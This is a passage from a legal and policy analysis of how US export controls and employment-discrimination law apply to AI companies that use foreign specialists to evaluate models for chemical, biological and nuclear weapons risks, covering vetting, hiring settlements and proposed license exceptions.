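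Separate teams reduce these encounters. The company could put the Chinese national on cyber evaluations and give the biological team its own storage, meetings and message channels. A similar division failed in John Reece Roth's project because weekly reports carried restricted information across it, so an evaluation team should write two versions of each report. The general version might state that the model gave seven of ten production steps correctly, while a restricted annex lists the steps. Removing the virus's name from the general version is not enough if the method remains.

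Staff also need training on informal conversations, because an evaluator who would never email a transcript to an unlicensed colleague might still explain over lunch why the model's answer was wrong. Regular audits can compare the access log with the list of licenses to check whether people saw only what their status allowed, but they will not detect what people tell each other in conversation.

### Vetting and the "substantive contacts" test

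A plan also has to address whether each evaluator is trustworthy. Just Security recommends making vetting stricter as the possible harm increases, much as the government does for its own jobs.

| Access | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a check against government lists |
| Questioning unreleased models, or running chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluations | A closer review of the person's foreign contacts |
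| Moving a model's weights or disabling its safeguards | The most rigorous checks |

For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider factors such as foreign influence, divided loyalties and financial trouble. Just Security also recommends a detailed questionnaire and continued checks after hiring. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which has drafted a security standard for AI, similarly proposes graduated vetting and monitoring.

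The middle level is adapted from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which provides that nationality alone does not bar someone from receiving defense articles or technical data. An organization can screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with countries on the State Department's denial list, including regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. It can instead rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where it operates.

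This section is an exemption for foreign companies, foreign government bodies and international organizations that already have approval to receive defense articles. It covers transfers to their own employees who hold another country's citizenship. An AI company in San Francisco cannot use it to avoid a license. For example, if the State Department had approved the transfer of a transcript to a British institute, the institute might be able to show it to an Indian citizen on its London staff after screening him. The American company would still need a DSP-5 to show the same transcript to an Indian citizen in California.

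The company can still use the test as a checklist, but applying it mechanically would flag almost everyone from China, because even a Chinese evaluator who calls her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. That would bring back the nationality rule the test was meant to replace. A reviewer needs to ask whether the contact gives anyone leverage over the evaluator or a way to obtain information from her. The same questions make sense for the US citizen on the team, who could have a business partner in Shanghai.

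State law limits how an employer can investigate an employee. In California, a company that hires an investigator to report on an employee must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. But an evaluator who cannot see the report cannot correct mistakes in it, such as confusion with someone of the same name.

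Federal help with vetting could avoid some of these problems. Under the kind of assistance listed in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. According to Just Security, the memorandum permits this help but does not guarantee it to any company. The help was still only a possibility when Just Security wrote about it, after the controls on Anthropic's models had ended, and it is unclear whether any agency has since vetted an AI company's staff. A favorable recommendation would not be an export license, though a company could presumably mention it in a license application.

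### What a plan cannot do

A technology control plan gives no legal permission to share controlled information. A Brazilian employee who needs a license to read a Nipah virus protocol still needs it even if the company has excellent security and has vetted him for months. The plan can support his license application, but it can't shorten the government's review. It can also reduce the number of employees who need a license by keeping most of them away from controlled information.

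A plan also does not settle how to classify an answer that nobody has seen. The company can label a folder "Nipah virus" and limit it to people with the right license, but the label is only a prediction of what the model will write. Suppose the Brazilian has his BIS license and the company lets him question the model directly. If an answer about Nipah virus also discusses modifying anthrax to defeat medical treatment, he may have read ITAR technical data that his license does not cover.

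A good plan would limit the damage by having the Brazilian stop reading and tell the company's export control officer, who would restrict access to the transcript and use the log to find out what he had seen. The company would still have to decide what to report. DDTC's guidance treats any unauthorized access to technical data as a violation that the employer must report, and it makes no exception for an employer that could not have known what the data would be.

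## Restricting a team to US persons: the General Motors settlement

A company could avoid export licenses and much of the work of a technology control plan by hiring only US persons to test its models. Export law does not require this, and a company that does it carelessly can break employment law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department finding that its export checks discriminated against noncitizens.

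### Whom the hiring law protects

Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, covers hiring, firing, and recruitment or referral for a fee. Under its general rule, reprinted in the Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), an employer may not discriminate by national origin against anyone with permission to work, or by citizenship status against a "protected individual".

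That group consists of US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents, according to a Justice Department question-and-answer sheet reproduced by the law firm Arent Fox (2019). Green card holders who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible are no longer in the group. A British evaluator on a work visa is not in it either, so section 1324b does not stop a company from rejecting him for lacking a green card. The section does protect an American whom a company passes over in favor of a visa holder.

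According to PolicyRisk's *Unfair Immigration-related Employment Practices* (2026), the statute exempts employers with three or fewer employees. It also allows citizenship restrictions required by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. National-origin claims against larger employers fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which also covers job assignments. A company can therefore keep the British evaluator out of a folder on ricin until it has a license, but keeping out the Iranian-born green card holder because of where she was born would expose it to a Title VII claim.

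Employers have argued that export rules require them to restrict hiring. The Justice Department rejects this in its fact sheet *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), noting that the ITAR and the EAR "don't contain employment or hiring requirements." A company can hire a foreign person first and apply for a license afterward.

The law firm Pillsbury warned that the department's expectations could make it harder for companies to comply with export controls. This is a fair concern with foreign persons, because an employer has to plan around a license that may never be granted. It applies much less to refugees and green card holders, who don't need a license.

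### What General Motors asked of its new hires

Every US employer must use Form I-9 to check that a new employee has permission to work. The employee chooses from official lists of documents, and can show either one document that proves both identity and permission to work or a separate document for each. A driver's license and an ordinary Social Security card are enough, and neither shows whether the holder is a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee.

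Unlike the I-9 check, an export check is meant to establish a person's citizenship or immigration status. An employer that runs the two together will probably reject a driver's license and Social Security card and ask for a green card, which the I-9 rules forbid it to demand.

The Justice Department opened its investigation of General Motors in July 2020. According to its *Settlement Agreement* with the company, staff at headquarters and at least one field office asked newly hired noncitizens for specific documents, or for more than the law required, from July 2019 to May 2021. The department said this happened because the company had combined the two checks.

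Until at least September 2021, General Motors also required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The export check did not require the passport. If the Iranian-born evaluator shows her green card, the company knows she is a US person, and her Iranian passport doesn't change that. Someone whose passport had expired could also lose a job under this rule if they were afraid to ask their home government for a new one.

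General Motors denied breaking the law, and no judge ruled on the findings. The payment was slightly less than today's maximum civil penalty for a single EAR violation. The company also agreed to two years of monitoring and to these changes, among others:

- It would collect and store export documents separately from I-9 documents, even when an employee used the same document for both.
- It would name a different contact person for each check.
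- It would explain the legal basis for any export form that asked about citizenship.
- It would stop asking permanent residents for foreign passports.

An AI company can copy most of this easily. Deciding whom to check is harder, because the Justice Department advises employers to run export checks only on workers whose jobs require controlled items. The status check that Just Security suggests for ordinary employees could go further than that advice allows. The company could defend checking everyone who can query an unreleased model, since any of them might obtain controlled information from it, but it would struggle to justify checking the kitchen staff.

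### The SpaceX suit and how it ended

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs and had refused to hire or consider them. SpaceX had stated in job postings that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

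In a November 2023 filing, SpaceX replied that export laws put "strict limitations on who it can employ," according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX*. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, complained that it could not even hire Canadians. Neither point rebuts the allegation, because a refugee may see rocket designs on the same terms as a citizen, even though a Canadian on a work visa may need a license.

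No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The department had brought the case before an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside a government agency. SpaceX persuaded a federal court in Texas that this system was probably unconstitutional, and the court's injunction halted the case for more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025).

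In February 2025, a month after the change of administration, the department moved to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents it from bringing the same claims again. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* records the motion. Another employer could still raise SpaceX's constitutional objection, but it would first have to pay for a federal lawsuit.

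### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department kept its reading of export law after it dropped the SpaceX case. In November 2025 it settled with Jonal Laboratories, which for two years had limited all its jobs to citizens and green card holders, partly because it misunderstood the ITAR. The *Settlement Agreement* notes that Jonal never announced the policy or had occasion to apply it. Jonal denied liability and paid no penalty, but it had to make clear in its policies that neither set of export rules requires or authorizes such a limit.

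The export fact sheet also remains in use. According to the Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026*, a Florida staffing company agreed in January 2026 to use it to train employees. In March, a manufacturer and distributor in Miami agreed to correct its incomplete description of who counts as a US person.

Most recent cases, however, concern employers that preferred visa holders. The department relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025 and announced the initiative's thirteenth settlement, with OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig, in August 2026. In October the government reached a $5 million settlement with the grocery delivery company Instacart over similar allegations, according to ABC News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026).

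The OpenAI case concerned sponsoring foreign employees for green cards. An employer must first advertise the job in good faith and find no qualified US worker. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, made applicants mail paper forms and advertised on the radio late at night. The department's findings covered five OpenAI advertisements and one Statsig recruitment. OpenAI denied the findings, according to the *Settlement Agreement*, but the two companies agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties and set aside $2 million for back pay.

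If a company wants its Brazilian virologist to read every answer about Nipah virus without a license, it has a good reason to sponsor him for a green card. But it must give American virologists a fair chance at the job, even if it has already spent months getting a license for him.

### Three job advertisements

Suppose the company in San Francisco is recruiting another weapons-risk evaluator and is considering three wordings for the advertisement that differ in who may apply.

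| Applicant | "US citizens only" | "US persons only" | "Must be able to obtain export authorization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian-born green card holder | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible |
| Refugee from Syria | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible |
| Canadian on a temporary visa | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible |
| Chinese national on a temporary visa | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible, but the State Department would probably refuse a license for weapons data |

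Limiting an ordinary evaluation job to US citizens is unlawful because it excludes protected people who could read every export-controlled answer without a license. The Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* describes a Virginia staffing firm, Teamed for Learning, that paid $3,000 in 2024 after limiting two jobs to citizens without a legal basis. A citizens-only restriction can be lawful if the job falls within the statute's exception, but the company's own preference for citizens is not enough. For example, a government contract for work on nuclear weapons data might require the evaluator to hold a security clearance, which normally requires citizenship.

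A "US persons only" restriction is harder to judge. If the company applies the full definition of a US person, the restriction excludes nobody whom section 1324b protects from citizenship discrimination. But the Justice Department tells employers not to use export rules as a reason to limit jobs by immigration status. *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, interprets recent cases as showing that the department considers a US-person-only hiring policy too broad.

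The fact sheet does not bind courts. General Motors, SpaceX and Jonal are also weak precedents against this wording, because each case concerned people who were US persons. The company would have a reasonable defense under section 1324b, but some federal courts have let noncitizens without green cards sue private employers under 42 U.S.C. 1981, a civil rights law. An employer could also misapply the phrase by excluding refugees and people granted asylum, as Jonal did and SpaceX allegedly did.

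"Must be able to obtain export authorization" comes closest to what the export rules require, but it could mislead job applicants. The employer applies for the license, not the applicant, and a refugee who needs no authorization might think she has to get some. A clearer version would be: "This job involves export-controlled information. We may need government authorization before some employees can see it."

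The company also has to follow its own advertisement when it hires. If it prints the third wording but discards every application from a visa holder, it is in effect hiring only US persons. According to another article on JD Supra, the Justice Department expects employers to allow reasonable time to get a license when they cannot keep the new employee away from controlled technology. A wait that is reasonable for a permanent evaluator may not be reasonable for a consultant on a four-week test.

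In interviews, an employer may generally ask whether applicants have the right to work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship. Asking for their exact citizenship status at first contact is riskier, because rejected applicants may conclude that they were turned down for their answer. The employer can usually wait until it has chosen someone to do the export check, then explain why it is asking.

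Penalties for advertisements are small by the standards of export law. In 2026 the Justice Department's maximum was $4,730 per advertisement, and the technology company Galent paid $141,900 for at least 30. A company that fears a six-figure export penalty may therefore be tempted to risk a restrictive advertisement. Back pay can make that risk more expensive. The Justice Department said the size of OpenAI's settlement reflected the harm of shutting workers out of highly paid jobs, and an evaluator at a leading laboratory would have such a job. Using software to write advertisements does not protect a company from penalties either. Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, an IT firm in Virginia, paid $9,460 over two advertisements that an AI tool had written.

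A ruling in August 2026 may make discriminatory job advertisements harder to penalize. An administrative law judge dismissed a complaint against Boston Consulting Group over its part in a job board for H-1B visa holders, holding that a discriminatory advertisement is not by itself a separate violation of the statute. Attorney General Todd Blanche let the decision stand despite an appeal from 13 Republican members of Congress, according to INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026). A green card holder who saw a "US citizens only" advertisement but did not apply might therefore have no claim. If she applied and the company rejected her, she could still use the advertisement as evidence.

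### Foreign-influence checks in California

A company that hires without regard to citizenship may want to investigate evaluators' foreign ties more closely. Most leading AI laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act can deter such checks because an employee may ask for a copy of an outside investigator's report. For example, if a confidential source tells an investigator that an evaluator's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, an evaluator who obtains the report may be able to identify the source and warn the partner.

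The company could have its own security staff interview her instead, since that right applies only to reports from third parties. But few companies have staff who can assess a foreign intelligence threat, and California has separate rules on public records that employers gather themselves. Just Security also mentions state privacy laws and rules on automated decisions, which could matter if the company used an AI model to screen its evaluators.

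Just Security proposes that Congress override the California act and similar state laws for certain sensitive AI jobs. The change would remove only the procedural requirements that obstruct security checks. The number of people affected would depend on which jobs Congress listed. A list limited to people who run weapons evaluations or can copy a model's weights might cover a few dozen employees at a company, while one that included everyone with access to an unreleased model could cover most of the company's engineers.

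The proposal would not change federal discrimination law. A company could withhold an investigator's report from a Chinese-born US citizen, but it still could not reject her because of her national origin. If she sued, it might have to show a court the evidence it had withheld.

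## OpenAI's request for a general authorization

A company that hires foreign specialists still has to get an export license for each one. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to remove that requirement for safety testing. The request is one paragraph of an 11-page submission by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025). Most of the submission is about electricity, factories and job training.

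Lehane was answering a public call for comments from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In its Federal Register notice, OSTP asked respondents to identify each rule "with specificity", including a citation where there was one. Lehane named the two agencies but no section of their regulations.

### What OpenAI asked for, and what it left open

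Lehane asked OSTP to have BIS and DDTC issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and "other sensitive domains". A general authorization is a standing permission for a class of disclosures. Under one, the company in San Francisco could show its Brazilian virologist a model's answers about Nipah virus on the first day of a test. The request also covers ordinary exports, such as sending a transcript to a British institute. The term "safety work" is broad enough to include the work of engineers who build filters after a test.

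The agencies could instead confirm that companies need no authorization, but this would be harder to justify under the current rules. BIS could decide that a model's answers are never technology, but then the rules also wouldn't apply if a developer's public chatbot taught a stranger abroad to make ricin. Or BIS could decide that the rules don't cover disclosures made for a protective purpose. But the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, not why someone wants to read it, and entry 1E001 has no exception for good intentions. With a general authorization, the agencies would avoid both problems by treating the disclosures as covered by the rules and permitting them.

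Lehane wrote that the change would let companies test with "vetted personnel" and avoid a lengthy licensing process, but he did not say who would vet the personnel or clear the testing protocols. OpenAI was more specific in the submission's next item, where it asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for testing whether models produce child abuse material, under protocols cleared by the department's own specialists or a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

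One candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models under agreements with the major laboratories, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Lehane separately asked for CAISI to become companies' single "front door" to the government. But testing a model takes different skills from investigating a virologist's ties abroad, and Lehane did not suggest that CAISI do both.

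The request also does not specify nationalities, so read literally it would cover a vetted Chinese national on the same terms as a vetted Canadian. The State Department is unlikely to accept this.

Lehane also gave no example of a test that OpenAI had delayed, narrowed or limited to US persons because of export rules. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the submission as a sign that the obstacles "appear to pose genuine operational challenges". It is weak evidence for that, because OSTP had invited companies to list rules they wanted relaxed, and an authorization would reduce OpenAI's legal risk even if licensing had never delayed a test. But OpenAI had a good reason to leave out details, since describing how foreign staff had read controlled answers without a license would have meant admitting a violation.

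### A more detailed proposal

Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues published a plan that fills some of these gaps. They want both agencies to start by issuing guidance on AI biosecurity evaluations. The guidance would confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security and explain which kinds of license suit them, including multi-year licenses. It could settle practical questions such as how a company should describe answers that a model has not yet written.

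The guidance would also set up faster review of evaluators' license applications, with guaranteed response times. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose a number of days, but the number matters. In a three-week evaluation, a five-day answer would let the Brazilian take part in most of the work, while a 30-day answer would come too late unless the company had applied in advance. BIS already has a 90-day limit that it reportedly misses, so a guarantee would need some consequence for lateness. Sending late cases to a senior official would be a mild one. Automatic approval would be more effective, but it could let a foreign evaluator receive a ricin protocol before anyone had finished reviewing the application.

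CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* points out that "US persons" can include companies under these controls, so the confirmation sought on the rule against supporting weapons programs would have to protect companies as well as their staff.

Guidance cannot remove a license requirement that is written into the regulations. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also propose a new license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organizations could use them to test models with foreign specialists, and to work on safeguards, without applying case by case. They suggest these possible conditions:

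- The foreign specialists would have to come from specified low-risk jurisdictions.
- The organization would need biosecurity procedures and would have to screen its personnel.
- It would have to keep its evaluation records for the government to review.
- It would undergo periodic audits.

They leave open which countries count as low-risk, who approves the organizations and who audits them. They also urge BIS and DDTC to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations at the same time, because companies usually test for all of these risks together.

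### A British, a Brazilian and a Chinese evaluator

The exception's usefulness would depend largely on which countries it covered. The obvious list is the Australia Group's members, since the EAR already treat them as lower risks for chemical and biological technology. Suppose BIS and DDTC adopted that list and approved the company in San Francisco.

A British evaluator would gain little from the EAR exception, because he can already read, without a license, a model's instructions for producing Nipah virus and nearly every other listed pathogen, toxin and precursor chemical. The exception would add instructions for ricin, saxitoxin and their genetic elements. Most of his gain would come from the ITAR exemption, which would let him read weapons data, such as a method for turning anthrax into a weapon. DDTC's existing exemptions for close allies exclude such data, so it would have to go further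 to grant this one.

The Brazilian, who needs a license for all of this material, would gain nothing because Brazil is not in the Australia Group. The agencies could draw up a longer list of countries, but recent policy makes Brazil an awkward addition. In its November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed Brazil among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for advanced semiconductors. The risk that chips will be diverted on the way to a data center in São Paulo is weak evidence about a virologist in California, but an official would still have to explain why Brazil was risky for one purpose and safe for the other.

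The Chinese national would fail almost any country-based test. OpenAI's wording implies vetting individuals, which could allow her to join the evaluations that the Commerce Department regulates. For weapons data, the State Department would also have to make an exception to section 126.1 of the ITAR, which rules out nearly all exemptions for China.

The table compares the two approaches for biological and chemical evaluations when the evaluators are on temporary visas and have never held another citizenship or permanent residency.

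| Evaluator | What needs a license now | Exception limited to Australia Group nationals | Exception for any vetted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Ricin, saxitoxin and weapons data | No license needed | No license needed |
| Brazilian | All listed pathogens, toxins and precursors, and weapons data | License still needed for all of it | No license needed |
| Chinese | The same as the Brazilian, with a policy of denial for weapons data | License still needed for all of it | Still excluded from weapons data unless the State Department changes section 126.1 |

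Some people from approved countries would still be excluded. The ITAR count past citizenships, so a British evaluator who had given up Iranian citizenship could read the ricin answers but not the anthrax ones, unless DDTC wrote the exemption to ignore former nationalities. A French professor who advised a small firm that lacked government approval would need a license, however trustworthy she was. The cost of screening and audits might keep many such firms from seeking approval.

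Nuclear evaluations would remain difficult for everyone. OpenAI's request and the plan from Bloomfield and colleagues cover nuclear risks, but both are addressed to BIS and DDTC. Neither agency could let the British evaluator read unpublished instructions for enriching uranium, because the Energy Department administers Part 810. Neither agency could give anyone, including US citizens, access to Restricted Data.

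### Whether impostors could use the exception

A group that wanted weapons knowledge could set up a company, call it an evaluator and bring in foreign specialists to read what a model produced. Licensing gives the government a chance to prevent this, because officials see each specialist's resume before the release. Under an exception, the government would rely more on audits, which take place after the release and cannot undo what a specialist has already learned.

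Bloomfield and colleagues would admit only approved organizations that screen their staff. This answers the objection well if approval comes before the first disclosure. The EAR already work this way for some encryption products, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), qualify for the encryption exception only after the company submits a classification request. BIS could similarly require evaluators to register in advance and name the developer whose model they are testing. OpenAI's request contains no test for organizations, so it is much more vulnerable to the objection.

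An impostor would also gain less from the exception than one might expect. Anyone can already question a public model in private, and a spy would do so without seeking a license exception. It is harder to get an unreleased model without safeguards, a grading guide with the right answers, or an expert to correct the model's mistakes, because a developer or an established evaluator would have to provide them. Requiring the developer to check every outside firm and name it to the government would therefore do more good than an elaborate definition of "evaluator".

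### Dangerous results in more hands

An exception could also spread the results more widely. For example, a developer that now relies on one American to grade its model's answers about ricin might, under the exception, send them to three outside firms that employ ten foreign specialists in total. Each firm would have to keep records for the government, so a requirement meant to catch abuse could leave copies of the most dangerous answers at all three firms.

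The present rules do not prevent this kind of spread. The developer could show the same answers to 500 US persons without a license, because the deemed export rule restricts readers by nationality, not by number. If the number of copies is the danger, the agencies should limit copies directly. They could require the developer to hold the only full transcript and have graders and auditors read it on the developer's system.

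*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to scientific data, proposing tiers of access with stricter controls on more hazardous pathogen data. Under a similar system for evaluations, a specialist who grades one step of a toxin protocol might never see the others. This would work badly for tests of whether a model can guide someone through the whole process, because the grader has to judge whether the steps fit together.

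### Liability as a reason to test

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that export liability gives developers a reason to test their models. A broad exemption for AI companies could remove that reason, which is also an argument against relaxing the rules too far.

Their own exception would preserve the developer's reason to test, because it would cover disclosures within an evaluation but not the model's answers to the public. The developer could show a British specialist the ricin protocol without a license but could still face a penalty if the released model gave the protocol to a user in London. If BIS instead accepted OpenAI's alternative and confirmed that no authorization was necessary because a model's answers are not technology, the developer would no longer have the risk of that penalty as a reason to test.

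The incentive may currently be fairly weak. Liability begins when a foreign person receives a controlled answer, not when the developer releases a model that could produce one. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. BIS would therefore need evidence of a particular conversation to prove a violation, and usually only the developer and the user have that evidence.

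Liability can also discourage testing. Because civil liability is strict, a developer that never tests its model can still owe a civil penalty, but prosecutors would struggle to show that it acted willfully. If the developer tests the model, finds a working ricin protocol and releases the model unchanged, the test report could become evidence in a criminal case, so a lawyer concerned only with avoiding prosecution might advise against testing.

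The agencies could reduce this risk by promising lower penalties to developers that test carefully and act on what they find. In its Just Security article on model outputs, the Law Reform Institute similarly recommends rewarding developers for strong internal controls. The institute considers it unrealistic to require developers to block every controlled answer, and would set stricter standards for the most sensitive technologies than for most dual-use items. The promise would have to exclude developers that found a serious problem and ignored it, since otherwise they could qualify for lower penalties just by testing.

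### The government's response

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have issued the authorization that OpenAI requested, the guidance or either of the proposed exceptions. OSTP received 793 comments and had said in advance that it would not respond to individual submissions, so the lack of a reply does not mean that it refused the request. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, OSTP was to follow up on the comments by working with agencies on "appropriate action". No such action on weapons evaluations appears to be public.

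The closest thing to a general authorization was Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 26, 2026, which eased the controls on Mythos 5. The wording quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* covers foreign employees without listing acceptable countries. The letter shows that the department can authorize a group of organizations quickly and trust them to manage their own staff. But it lifted only a requirement that the department had imposed on one model two weeks earlier. If Mythos 5 had given the Brazilian an unpublished method for growing Nipah virus, the ordinary license requirement for that technology would still have applied.

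The White House has taken more interest in government testing than in companies' own tests. Officials reportedly planned to allow 90 days for the voluntary review in the June 2 executive order but cut it to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Thirty days is less than half the average time BIS took to process a license application in 2025. If a company applied for the Brazilian's license on the day it handed over its model, the government would probably finish its tests before BIS decided on the application.

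BIS could act quickly. Its November chip rule took effect on the day of publication, with another 60 days for comments, but the rule's summary does not mention safety testing. No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create an exception for evaluators.

No other leading laboratory or outside evaluator appears to have made a similar request in public, although some of the hundreds of other comments to OSTP may contain one. Most of the public argument for it has come from the Law Reform Institute, whose two leaders wrote the detailed proposal with Bloomfield. Support is therefore narrow, and officials could reasonably ask other companies whether they have the same problem.

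In the meantime, a company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular disclosure. BIS will say whether the disclosure needs a license and whether it is likely to grant one, but a favorable answer does not bind it to issue the license later. The company would learn much more by asking whether ten published steps become controlled technology when a model puts them in order than by asking whether a Canadian may read about Nipah virus, which the country chart already shows. If BIS published its answer, other evaluators could use it too.
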